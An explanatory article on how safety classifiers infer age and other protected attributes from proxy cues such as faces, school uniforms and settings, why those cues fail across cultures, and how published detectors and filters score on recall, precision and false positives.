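# Proxy cues for age and other protected attributes in safety classifiers, and how they fail across cultures

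## What safety classifiers infer about people, and from which signs

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that decides whether a piece of content, a request or an account breaks a safety rule or needs restriction. Online services run these models on photographs, messages and user accounts, in volumes too large for human moderators to review. Many of the rules concern people, such as bans on sexual images of anyone under 18 or on insults aimed at a religion. The model seldom has a record of who the people are, so it infers this from signs such as a face, a garment, a room or a way of writing. A sign that reliably indicates youth or religion in one country may mean something else in another.

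When OpenAI released image generation for its GPT-4o model in March 2025, it did not let users edit realistic pictures of children. The service therefore had to sort uploaded photographs by the age of the people in them without knowing their birth dates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a filter that labels each picture as "no photorealistic person", "photorealistic adult" or "photorealistic child". The filter chooses "child" if a picture shows both an adult and a child. It also chooses "child" in borderline cases because OpenAI tuned it towards caution, and the company warned that it may mislabel adults who look young.

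### From a picture to a verdict

In most of the smaller image classifiers, a feature extractor turns the picture into a long list of numbers, and a second component turns that list into a score or label. Four of the five widely used classifiers examined in *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) use CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, as the feature extractor. Several are NSFW classifiers, which flag sexual or otherwise "not safe for work" images. Newer systems often use a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. The operator supplies the picture and written rules, and the model responds in text. This makes the rules easy to change but slows classification. LlavaGuard, a model of this type with seven billion parameters, takes more than four seconds per image according to *KidsNanny* (2026).

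A classifier acts on a score only when the score crosses a set threshold. Amazon's Rekognition, for instance, returns an age range for each face it finds. If the range is 16 to 24, a rule that flags the picture when the lower end is below 18 treats the person as a minor, while a rule that uses the midpoint, 20, treats them as an adult. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025) tested both rules in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*. The lower-end rule caught 64.1 per cent of the images with children, compared with 61.0 per cent for the midpoint rule, but it roughly doubled the false alarm rate, from 2.5 to 5.1 per cent.

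Services run classifiers on both content and accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes filters on the training data, the user's written request, any uploaded picture and the finished image before the user sees it. ChatGPT also runs an age prediction model on accounts. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the model's inputs as the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the usual hours of activity and patterns of use over time. When the model is unsure, the account gets the under-18 version of the service, and an adult can leave that version by proving their age, for instance with a selfie.

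Stacking filters catches more violations, but each added filter can also block something harmless. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 reports a test in which a grader judged 685 generated images to break the rules. The image check caught 598 of them, the check on the written request caught another 60, and 27 got past both. On the 2025 system, OpenAI measured the effect of letting the chat model refuse requests on top of the other filters, using conversations that outside testers had written to probe the safeguards. The share of cases without a forbidden output rose from 95.5 to 97.1 per cent, while the share without a wrongful refusal fell from 94.1 to 85.6 per cent.

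### Counting the errors

A classifier over-blocks when it restricts content or people that the rule permits, and under-blocks when it lets through content or people that the rule should restrict. Three rates describe how much a classifier does of each, and OpenAI's filter for photographs of children illustrates them. OpenAI tested the filter on nearly 4,000 images, of which 1,113 were realistic pictures of children, and published its precision and recall. The counts below are calculated from those rounded figures, so they are approximate.

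| | Labelled "child" | Not labelled "child" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic pictures of children | 1,080 | 33 | 1,113 |
| All other images | 270 | about 2,600 | about 2,900 |

- **Recall** is the share of true cases that the classifier flags: 1,080 of 1,113, or 97 per cent. The 33 misses are under-blocking.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are correct: 1,080 of 1,350, or 80 per cent.
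- **The false positive rate** is the share of permitted cases that the classifier wrongly flags: 270 of about 2,900, or 9 per cent. These 270 are over-blocking.

The false positive rate depends heavily on which images are counted. Many of the 2,900 other images show no realistic person, and the filter seldom labelled those as children. The set also included 919 realistic pictures of adults. The filter labelled only 77.6 per cent of these as adults, and since it almost never missed a person altogether, it must have labelled nearly all the rest as children, which is about 200 adults, or one in five. An average over the whole test set hides this, and would also hide an even higher rate for a particular group of adults.

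Precision also depends on what share of the images show children. Children appear in more than a quarter of OpenAI's test images. If they appeared in one upload in twenty, a filter with the same recall and 9 per cent false positive rate would be correct in only about a third of the cases it flagged.

### Intended inference and unintended dependence

Age, sex, ethnicity, religion and disability are protected attributes, which means that law or policy limits unequal treatment based on them. A proxy cue is an observable sign, such as a garment, that a classifier uses in place of an attribute it cannot observe. Whether using one is a fault depends on what the safety rule is about.

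Some rules depend on a protected attribute, so the classifier is meant to infer it. A ban on sexual images of minors, for example, cannot work without a judgement of age. For pictures, the classifier often estimates apparent age, meaning how old the person looks to an observer, rather than the age on record. Kireev and colleagues told their annotators, the people who label the data, to judge only apparent age and not to look anybody up, because many jurisdictions include apparent age in their definition of child sexual abuse material. Using apparent age also lets the same rule cover drawings, whose subjects have no birth date. For accounts, the classifier estimates the owner's true age, so the estimate is either right or wrong.

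Other rules have nothing to do with the attribute. A rule against nudity applies equally to men and women, and a rule against threats applies to every dialect. If a nudity filter reacts to women's faces, or a filter for abusive text reacts to a dialect, it shows unintended dependence, meaning that its results vary with something that should not matter. The problem in these cases is that the attribute affects the result at all, whereas with age the problem is that the estimate is poor, or poor for some people. A model can have both problems. For example, a filter that is supposed to estimate age may do so less accurately for one ethnic group than for another.

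Deleting a protected attribute from a model's input, the obvious remedy for discrimination, does not work when the model is meant to infer that attribute. A filter that infers age receives no date of birth to delete, and it could not do its job without any signs of age.

Deleting a protected attribute from the data does not stop a classifier from depending on it unintentionally. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the standard reason, which is that other features also encode the attribute. Names in a résumé can reveal gender, for example, as can a browsing history taken as a whole. In images, this duplication is extensive. Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, trained models to tell images of people labelled female from images of people labelled male, and then hid more and more of each image. They scored the models by how often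 an image from one group ranked above an image from the other, so guessing gives 50 per cent. On COCO, a common collection of everyday photographs, the score was 93.4 per cent with the full image and 74.8 with only a white silhouette on a black background. It was still 70.8 when a solid rectangle hid the person and only the surroundings were visible, and 58.0 with only the average colour of the whole image, which is just three numbers. The colour result is probably due to many of the men standing on green sports fields and many of the women being photographed close up.

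One could instead try to remove the attribute from the list of numbers that the feature extractor produces. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on this for linear methods, in which both the eraser and the reader that tries to detect the attribute only take weighted sums. Its medical example is a set of chest X-rays in which patients with a collapsed lung more often have a chest tube. If an eraser hides the tube from every linear reader across the whole set, then either it has also removed the linear signal for the collapsed lung, or a linear reader can still detect the tube among patients who share a diagnosis. The proof requires only that the task and the attribute are correlated in the data. The same limit would apply to a nudity filter if its training pictures showed women undressed more often than men.

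### Two definitions of a proxy, tried on a school uniform

"Proxy" has several technical meanings, and two of them matter most for classifiers. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, require two things: the feature must be strongly associated with the protected attribute, and it must influence the output. They measure association in both directions, with the formula

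d(X, Z) = 1 − (H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)) / H(X, Z)

where X is the feature, Z the attribute, H(X|Z) the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known, and H(X, Z) the uncertainty about the pair. The result is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 when each gives away the other. Influence is the chance that the output changes when one person's value of the feature is swapped for that of another person drawn at random.

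In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographed people, 300 of the 500 minors and 25 of the 500 adults wear a school uniform. The association score is only 0.17, although 92 per cent of the people in uniform are minors. The score is low because it also depends on how well being a minor predicts wearing a uniform, and 200 minors wear something else. Even if no adult wore a uniform, so that everyone in uniform was a minor, the score would rise only to 0.27.

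Datta and colleagues chose the two-way measure because a rich enough set of inputs predicts almost any attribute, so a one-way test would flag nearly every model. But the two-way measure understates signs that only part of a group shows. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes judging a feature by its most revealing value instead of an average over all its values. The uniform stands out on that test. Its likelihood ratio, the number of times more often a cue appears with the attribute than without it, is 60 per cent divided by 5 per cent, or 12. Sharma sets the threshold on this ratio instead of the resulting percentage because a percentage threshold is harder for signs of small groups to meet. To reach 95 per cent certainty, a sign needs a ratio of 19 if the group is half the population, and about 614 if it is 3 per cent.

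Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from causes. They draw a diagram of what influences what, and a proxy is anything downstream of the protected attribute that people choose to label as one, because they think it should not affect the prediction. The uniform qualifies: being of school age is a cause of wearing it. A model R is free of proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if

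P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

The "do" stands for an intervention, which here means putting everybody in a uniform, then taking it off everybody, and checking whether the distribution of verdicts stays the same. This changes the clothing but not the faces, whereas a comparison between people who happen to wear uniforms and people who do not would mix the two, since the wearers also have younger faces.

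Kilbertus and colleagues also show that leaving the proxy out is enough when it has no effect on the other features the model uses. A uniform in a photograph does not meet that condition, because it covers skin and changes the outline of the body. Their alternative is to include the proxy in the model and subtract its effect, which requires knowing how large the effect is.

A filter that reacts to uniforms uses a proxy under the causal definition, but under the definition of Datta and colleagues the answer depends on how much association one requires. Their method is also harder to apply to images because it searches the model's code for the intermediate step that acts as the proxy. They built it for decision trees, regressions and similar models, and a large image network has no line of code for "uniform". An auditor can apply the causal test to images more easily by making a counterfactual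 edit, which changes the clothing in a picture and keeps everything else fixed, and checking whether the filter's decision changes.

Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, objects to both definitions. A locker number in a sex-segregated gym reveals its user's sex, but sex does not reveal the locker number, so the two-way measure misses an obvious sign. The causal definition misses signs that only share a cause with the attribute. For example, an employer who wants staff with low medical bills might ask whether applicants are willing to gather shopping carts. Good health contributes to both the low bills and the willingness, but neither causes the other. Tschantz also points out that an association can be strong in one population and absent in another, so the uniform's ratio of 12 describes only those 1,000 people.

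Neither definition settles whether using the uniform is wrong. Datta and colleagues leave that question to a separate human judgement, while Kilbertus and colleagues make it part of choosing what to label a proxy. The uniform should not affect the verdict of a filter for violence, but in a filter for minors it is evidence of age, which is what the rule concerns, and the dispute is over how good that evidence is.

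### The families of cues

Classifiers can draw on many signs at once. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) names facial expression, attire and background as clues from which vision-language models infer private facts, and *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) says they can also infer demographics, location, income and lifestyle from pictures that look innocuous. A small figure, a backpack and a classroom may each be weak evidence of age but strong evidence together. For accounts, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* names the general topics of a user's conversations as another sign. The table sorts the signs into seven families and gives an example for each of a person or picture that a classifier could misjudge.

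| Family | Typical signs | Attribute they may stand for | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | skin texture, proportions, facial hair | age, sex, ethnicity | an adult who looks young |
| Body | height, build, pose, exposed skin | age, sex | a short adult whose face is out of frame |
| Dress | uniform, headscarf, swimwear | age, sex, religion | an adult in a school uniform at a costume party |
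| Setting | classroom, sports field, place of worship | age, sex, religion | a young teacher among pupils |
| Drawing style | large eyes, rounded heads, simple lines | age | an adult cartoon character |
| Speech | dialect, names, slang, language used at home | ethnicity, religion, age | a friendly greeting in a dialect the model has rarely met |
| Habits | hours of activity, topics, age of the account | age | an adult who asks for help with homework in the afternoon |

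## Why a cue learned in one culture misleads in another

A school uniform is good evidence of age in a country where many pupils and hardly any adults wear one. A classifier that learns this cue from photographs taken there will make mistakes when a service uses the classifier on photographs from a country where adults wear uniforms too, or where pupils do not.

### How a local association gets into a model

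The pictures used to train image models come disproportionately from a few rich countries. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) searched for place names in the English captions of three widely used collections, covering 20 everyday subjects such as houses, roads and wedding dresses. Of the captions that named a place, 48 per cent named one in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8 per cent one in Africa and 1.8 per cent one in South America. More than half of all captions named no place, so the full distribution may be different. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) found a similar imbalance in two earlier collections in *No Classification without Representation*. Among the pictures they could trace, about 45 per cent of those in ImageNet and 32 per cent of those in Open Images came from the United States, and about 2 per cent in each came from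 India.

How much a model can learn about a country's people depends on what the pictures of that country show, not just on how many there are. Basu and colleagues found more pictures of Norway than of Mexico, but the Norwegian ones mostly showed mountains, scenery and bridges, while the Mexican ones covered a wider range of subjects.

Cleaning the data can widen the imbalance. For DataComp, one of the three collections, researchers gathered 12.8 billion captioned pictures and used CLIP to discard those whose captions did not seem to match. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) repeated this step on a sample of 12.8 million and kept the best-matching 30 per cent. English captions passed 48 per cent of the time, far more often than captions in any other language, and most of the web domains with the lowest pass rates belonged to non-Western countries. Hong and colleagues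 also ran Amazon's Rekognition on a smaller sample, which included about 11,000 pictures with a single face. Rekognition classed 42 per cent more of these faces as male than as female before filtering, and 64 per cent more among those that passed. Women in their sixties passed less often than men of that age, but among under-20s it was boys who passed less often.

Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter removes a larger share of groups that were already scarce. The pattern did not fully hold when they sorted the faces by race, using CLIP's representation of it. The Asian group passed least often, but the White group, by far the largest, passed less often than the Latino and Black groups. All these groupings are guesses by software, and a low pass rate may depend more on a website's caption style than on who is in the picture. OpenAI never released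 the original CLIP's training pictures, so outsiders cannot check how skewed they were.

Skewed data do harm when a model learns a rule from them that fails elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls a rule a shortcut if it works on the training data and on test data from the same source, but not on data that differ systematically. In the paper's toy example, a network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left. It did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but could only guess when the shapes moved, because it had learned their position instead of their form. The paper also describes a pneumonia detector that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others,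 so this helped until the detector was used on scans from new hospitals. Similarly, a developer who trains and tests an age classifier on pictures from one country would see good results even if it relied on a cue that fails in other countries.

A model may judge age by clothing even though faces carry evidence of age in every country, because models do not always use the most reliable cue. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of bias on artificial data with two features, varying how well each predicted the label and how easy it was to extract. When one feature predicted the label 90 per cent of the time, deep networks could still rely more on the other, less reliable one if it was much easier to extract. Linear models showed little of this bias, and adding layers made it stronger. In images, a difference in size was enough to make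 ResNet-18, a common image network, rely too heavily on the larger of two coloured shapes, even when the smaller one predicted the label better.

Hermann and colleagues did not test clothing, but a uniform often fills more of a photograph than a face does, and its colours are easy to detect even when the picture is blurred. According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a shortcut becomes easier to learn as its correlation with the true label grows, so strict uniform rules would make a classifier more likely to rely on uniforms.

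### One uniform in three countries

Bayes' rule shows how large the resulting error can be. In a hypothetical example, one in five of the people pictured is a minor, whatever the country. In country A, 40 per cent of minors and 1 per cent of adults wear a school uniform. The chance that a person in uniform is a minor is therefore

P(minor | uniform) = (0.40 × 0.20) / (0.40 × 0.20 + 0.01 × 0.80) = 0.080 / 0.088 = 91 per cent.

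The same calculation for a person without a uniform gives 13 per cent. A model trained in A using only the uniform as a cue will apply these two figures wherever it is used.

In country B, university students also wear uniforms, so 20 per cent of adults wear one, and a person in uniform has only a 33 per cent chance of being a minor. In country C, hardly any schools have uniforms, and 2 per cent of minors and 1 per cent of adults wear one. The lack of a uniform there carries almost no information, so a person without one has a 20 per cent chance of being a minor, the same as anyone in the pictures. The model from A still puts that chance at 13 per cent.

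The last two rows of the table show the results for 1,000 people in each country, 200 of them minors. The service restricts everyone to whom the model gives a more than 50 per cent chance of being a minor.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors who wear a uniform | 40% | 40% | 2% |
| Adults who wear a uniform | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that a person in uniform is a minor | 91% | 33% | 33% |
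| Chance that a person without one is a minor | 13% | 16% | 20% |
| Minors restricted, of 200 | 80 | 80 | 4 |
| Adults restricted, of 800 | 8 | 160 | 8 |

The model over-blocks in B, where the false positive rate rises from 1 to 20 per cent, and under-blocks in C, where recall falls from 40 to 2 per cent. The service would see little sign of the problem in C if it looked only at overall accuracy. The model is right about 80 per cent of the people there, compared with 72 per cent in B, because most people are adults and it classifies nearly everyone in C as an adult.

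A real classifier would also use the face, but the error would persist. Suppose a person in C wears no uniform and has a kind of face six times as common among minors as among adults. If face and uniform are independent within each age group, the correct probability that the person is a minor is 60 per cent. The model from A treats the missing uniform as evidence of adulthood and gives 48 per cent, so it does not restrict the person. Suppose also that a student in B wears a uniform and has a kind of face six times as common among adults as among minors. The correct probability is 8 per cent, but the model gives 63 per cent and restricts the student.

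Adding pictures from B to the training data is only a limited fix. If a tenth of the pictures come from B and the rest from A, the estimate for a person in uniform falls only from 91 to 78 per cent. It drops below 50 per cent once nearly half of the pictures come from B, but by then it is too low for A, because no single estimate can be right for both countries.

A model could use a separate association for each country if it had the picture's country of origin, but guessing the country from people's looks works badly. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, had four models match faces to countries, with ten candidate countries for each ethnic group. One, BLIP-2, assigned 67 per cent of the White faces to the United States and 80 per cent of the Black faces to the Democratic Republic of Congo. A service may be able to get the country from the user's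 account and could then set a different threshold for each country, though this has its own drawbacks.

Thailand is a real case of the overlap in country B. A royal decree of 1956 governs student dress at Chulalongkorn University, where women wear a plain white short-sleeved shirt and a navy or black knee-length skirt. MUIC's *Uniform Policy*, at Mahidol University's international college, requires similar clothes everywhere on campus. The Ministry of Education (2018), in an English translation of its rule for schools, prescribes a white blouse and a pleated skirt in black, blue, navy or red. The university uniform has its own pin and belt buckle, and the school blouse has the school's initials sewn on the chest, but these details may be only a few pixels wide in a photograph.

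According to the Bangkok Post's *The dress code conundrum*, many Thai universities still require uniforms, although students campaign to make them optional. We cannot tell from these rules what share of adults in images wear one. The 20 per cent in the example would be far too high for the whole adult population, but it could be realistic for a service with mostly student-age users.

### Different frequency, different meaning, no recognition

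In country C the uniform fails as a cue because few pupils wear it, although it still belongs to school. In country B it has a different meaning, since it often marks a university student. A cue can also fail because the model does not recognise it, for example if pupils wear a local garment that was missing from the training pictures. Adding pictures of the garment can fix that problem, but a model that recognises a garment and misjudges who wears it needs to learn who wears it in that country.

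*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) found signs both that cues occur at unfamiliar rates in some places and that systems fail to recognise them. It tested six object-recognition systems, five of them commercial, on photographs of household items from 54 countries, and counted a system as correct if any of its five best guesses was right. Accuracy was about 10 per cent lower for households living on less than 50 dollars a month than for those on more than 3,500, and about 15 percentage points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. The setting was partly responsible. For example, toothbrushes often appeared outside a bathroom, because many of the poorer homes had none. A system that has learned to identify toothbrushes partly by a nearby sink can't use that cue in these photographs, although the toothbrush itself means the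 same everywhere.

Other items looked unfamiliar. All six systems labelled a photograph of soap from Nepal as food, such as bread, cheese or a burger. The annotators who judged the answers all lived in the United States, which could have introduced errors, though DeVries and colleagues thought the effect was very small.

Shankar and colleagues asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities, and gave these to a classifier trained on ImageNet. It often labelled them as chain mail, a kind of armour, and sometimes as an academic gown or a vestment. It is unclear which cue misled the classifier. These wrong labels are all for things people wear, and the embroidered clothes may have looked like armour, but when Shankar and colleagues mapped which parts of the pictures had influenced the result most, the maps highlighted the men's faces in every case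 they examined.

Sometimes the correct label for an object is missing from a dataset's list. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) searched the label lists of seven common datasets for 100 objects that seldom appear in household photographs, such as the calabash and the earthen pot. ImageNet's 1,000 labels covered eight of them, COCO's 80 labels covered two, and 34 were on none of the lists. Nwatu and colleagues also tried describing things by their use, so that a bed and a straw mat were both "an object that provides a place to sleep". This shrank the gap between rich and poor households in CLIP's results by a median of 6 percentage points, so some of the gap measured in such tests is due to the labels rather than to what the model can recognize.

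A model can even mistake a person for an animal. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP and BLIP-2 on Casual Conversations, a collection of videos in which people state their own age and gender. The newer part of the collection covers 5,567 people from seven countries. The models matched cropped faces against ImageNet's 1,000 labels, plus "people" and "face", and a result counted as harmful if most of the five best matches were apes, monkeys, pigs or cockroaches. CLIP gave harmful results for 72.9 per cent of faces with the darkest skin and 21.6 per cent of lighter ones. For BLIP-2 the figures were 44.5 and 6.7 per cent. BLIP-2 does better than CLIP on standard image tests, but its ratio between the two groups was about twice as large.

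The results for gender were less consistent. One version of CLIP gave harmful labels to 57.5 per cent of women and 27.5 per cent of men, whereas BLIP-2 gave them to more men than women. Hazirbas and colleagues also compared people with and without eight kinds of adornment, including hair coverings. Harmful labels were much less common when something such as a mask, eyewear or a beard hid part of the face, which suggests that the labels depended on facial features. The researchers drew no conclusion about hair coverings, so their study is not evidence that headscarves make harmful labels more likely.

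These gaps concern skin tone and gender, not country, and a cropped face gives a model less information than a whole photograph. They still matter for moderation because most of the widely used safety classifiers that Qu and colleagues examined take their features from CLIP. If CLIP represents some people's faces poorly, a classifier built on it receives poor information about them.

Changes of meaning are harder to detect, because the model may identify everything in the picture correctly. Nwatu and colleagues show photographs of charcoal from a household in Togo that cooks with it and one in Malawi that cleans teeth with it. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) tested models' knowledge of such meanings with 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries. In one Japanese pair, a guest gives a plate with either three fish, which is harmless, or four, which is offensive because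 the word for four sounds like the word for death. Models had to classify each picture as meaningful, offensive or neutral in the country named in the question. People from that country supplied the reference answers, but they did not always agree. Only 3,272 of 8,456 candidate pairs passed checks that included a majority verdict on both pictures.

The best of the 21 models, Gemini 3 Flash, classified both pictures correctly in 25.3 per cent of pairs, and GPT-5.2 did so in 22.7 per cent. Random guessing would give 11 per cent. Most models improved when they received a written description instead of the picture, but the best result, from GPT-5.2, was still only 45.3 per cent. So the models often lacked knowledge of the custom as well as the ability to see the relevant detail. They were worst at spotting the offensive pictures, so a safety classifier with the same weakness would block too few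 of them. Most of the test pictures are synthetic, and the models were less accurate on the real photographs.

### Whether newer models have narrowed the gap

Some recent results suggest that the best models have learned more about places that appear little in the training data. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) tests knowledge of African cultures in English and in African languages. On its written questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.7 per cent in English and 76.3 per cent in the African languages. On two general language tests, it lost more than 10 points when it switched from English, so its score for cultural knowledge fell less than its scores for language ability. These scores compare languages, so they do not show how the model does on Africa compared with the United States.

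Models still answer questions about some countries much better than others. In *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), they averaged 74.4 per cent on questions about everyday culture in the United States but about 47 per cent for North Korea and Algeria. The gap widened when the models had to name the region an item came from, perhaps because they default to well-documented regions when uncertain. A safety classifier that did the same would treat an unfamiliar garment as though it came from a better-documented country.

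The spread was smaller in *ValueGround* (2026), which tests whether models can connect pictures with the values common in a given country. Models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini averaged 68.8 per cent for the United States, the easiest country, and 58.1 per cent for Mexico, the hardest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites another study in which models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday life in the United States but only 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia.

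These figures do not form a trend, because the tests differ in countries, questions and models, and none of them repeats what DeVries and colleagues measured in 2019. Developers have also released stronger models since, but services that check large volumes of pictures have good reason to use small, fast models, which may perform worse. The four-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 14.9 per cent on Yerukola and colleagues' pairs, not far above guessing.

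Further training of the same small model also provides some evidence that a lack of suitable examples is part of the cause. Yerukola and colleagues trained it on about 64,000 synthetic pictures of customs from around the world, each with a written explanation, and excluded the customs that appear in the test. Its score rose to 27.7 per cent, above that of Gemini 3 Flash. The largest gains, of 15 to 25 points, came in South Asia, South-East Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, where models had done worst. The score fell by 11.5 points for Argentina, which had been one of the easier countries.

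## Deciding whether a person in an image is a minor

Online services restrict many non-sexual images of minors. Kireev and colleagues list YouTube and TikTok rules against showing minors drinking or smoking, and TikTok and Instagram limits on earning money from content featuring minors. To apply such a rule, a classifier has to estimate the age of a person in someone else's image. This is harder than estimating a user's age from a selfie taken for an age check, because the person in the image may be far from the camera, half hidden or drawn.

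### Why the rules turn on apparent age

People who apply these rules rarely know who is in the picture. *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues, 2017) reports that the victims in many British police cases are unidentified, so an analyst has to estimate their ages by eye. A law that required proof of actual age would be unenforceable in such cases, which is a practical reason for laws to cover people who appear to be minors. Some jurisdictions also cover drawings, and *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) notes that the legal status of fictional pictures varies around the world.

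The choice between apparent and actual age affects what counts as an error. If a 22-year-old looks 16, flagging the picture is a mistake under a rule about actual age but correct under one about apparent age. OpenAI treats flags on young-looking adults as mistakes. Kireev and colleagues' annotators would have labelled the 22-year-old a child, because they chose "child" whenever someone in the picture looked more likely than not to be under 18. Comparing error rates from the two tests is therefore risky.

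Apparent age also depends on the observer. Someone who grew up where university students wear uniforms may see an adult where another person sees a schoolgirl.

### Faces, captions and the rule that combines them

Most image-based detectors look for faces, estimate an age for each one and flag the picture if any estimate is below 18. This suits a rule that applies whenever a minor is present, but it makes false alarms more likely in group photographs. If a detector mistakes one adult in twenty for a minor, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 40 per cent of pictures that show ten adults.

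Kireev and colleagues tested Amazon's Rekognition on 10,000 captioned web pictures of people, of which 1,675 showed a child. With its more cautious rule, Rekognition found 64.1 per cent of the child images. It detected no face in 15.5 per cent of them, so even the most extreme age threshold could not raise recall above 84.5 per cent. At that threshold it also flagged 72.1 per cent of the pictures without children.

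The researchers also gave the captions alone to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. It identified 45.9 per cent of the child images and wrongly flagged 3.3 per cent of the others. Many captions do not mention the child in the picture, but the model also missed some that clearly imply one, such as "group of high school students standing by locker". One caption it wrongly flagged was "loft with twins open to the great room", where "twins" probably meant beds.

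Flagging a picture when either detector flagged it raised recall to 75.3 per cent. Recall would have been 81 per cent if the two detectors' misses were unrelated, so they tend to miss the same pictures. Rekognition alone wrongly flagged 5.1 per cent of the pictures without children, and the pair wrongly flagged 8.2 per cent. That is almost the sum of the two separate rates, so their false alarms hardly overlap.

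Creţu and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later compared more than 20 detectors on the same 10,000 pictures and 2,000 more from LAION-Face, in which every picture has a detectable face. The table shows the detectors with the highest recall for each type of input.

| Pictures | Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 web pictures with people | Captions only: DeepSeek-V3 | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
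| | Image only: LLaVA | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| | Both: LLaVA and a word list | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| 2,000 pictures with faces | Captions only: DeepSeek-V3 | 67.5% | 7.0% | 56.5% |
| | Image only: Rekognition | 86.1% | 7.1% | 62.2% |
| | Both: Rekognition and DeepSeek-V3 | 92.4% | 13.3% | 48.5% |

Rekognition did much better on the second collection than on the first, probably because every picture in the second has a face. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, does not need a face because it processes the whole picture and can also use the body, clothing, setting and drawing style. The tests compare complete detectors, so they do not show how much any of these cues contributed. LLaVA may have relied on classrooms and school uniforms, or it may have been better with small faces. Creţu and colleagues also tested MiVOLO, an age estimator that uses the body as well as the face, but it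 did not have the highest recall on either collection.

Many of the false alarms from the detector with 93.9 per cent recall come from its word list. The list has 556 English terms for young people, and the detector matches them even inside longer words, so "brat" also matches "celebration". Compared with LLaVA on the image alone, this detector found about 100 more of the 1,675 child images but wrongly flagged about 2,000 more of the other images. The list would also work poorly on captions in other languages.

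Caetano and colleagues reported a higher figure for a similar vision-language model, which detected 99 per cent of child images. But Creţu and colleagues point out that the test left out drawings and used only those child images whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family". Such pictures are probably easier to classify than average.

Creţu and colleagues tested whether developers could remove all pictures of children from the training data of image generators. The best detector removed 27.2 per cent of one collection. Generators trained on the rest were worse at producing playgrounds, and at producing young women when prompted with "woman" or "mother". Many pictures of playgrounds contain children, so the detector may have been right to remove them. The loss of young women suggests that it also removed many adults, perhaps because its word list includes "girl", which people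 often use for grown women.

### What agreement between two colleagues can show

All these recall figures depend on labels from very few people. Two of the researchers in Kireev and colleagues' study labelled the 10,000 pictures separately and then discussed their disagreements. They could not settle 63 of them, and left those pictures out of the tests. They report an agreement of about 0.98 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement:

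κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 63 disputes in 10,000 pictures, the observed agreement is 99.4 per cent. About 17 per cent of the pictures show children, so two people labelling at random in that proportion would agree 72 per cent of the time. With these numbers, the formula gives 0.98. The published figure therefore matches the agreement after discussion, and agreement between the first, independent labels was presumably lower.

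Kireev and colleagues conclude that the task is well defined and depends little on personal opinion. That may be true for toddlers and pensioners, who are easy to classify. But two colleagues can agree and both be wrong, especially if they have similar experience. If neither had seen a Thai university uniform, both might label a 20-year-old in a white blouse and dark skirt as a child, and their agreement would raise kappa. Measuring how much the labels depend on culture would require annotators from several countries to label the same pictures, or photographs of people whose ages are on record.

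People also agree less on harder material. Kloess and colleagues had a researcher and four police employees classify images from a real case, and found considerable agreement and disagreement. The coders judged more than age, so their results are not directly comparable with the 0.98. But in later discussions, the coders named the person's stage of development as one of the main difficulties.

### How often a "child" label is right

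OpenAI's 2025 filter for photographs of children reached 80 per cent precision in the company's test. Its precision would probably be lower on real uploads, because a smaller share of them would show children.

Suppose that 10 per cent of uploads show children and the rest show adults, and that the filter labels as children all of the 22.4 per cent of adults whom it does not label as adults. With its recall of 97 per cent, the share of "child" labels that are correct is then

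(0.97 × 0.10) / (0.97 × 0.10 + 0.224 × 0.90) = 0.097 / 0.299 = 32 per cent.

The assumption about the missed adults makes little difference. The filter must have labelled at least 186 of the 206 missed adults in the test as children, and using 186 raises the result only to 35 per cent. The mix of uploads matters more. If half of the uploads showed no people and 40 per cent showed adults, about half of the "child" labels would be correct.

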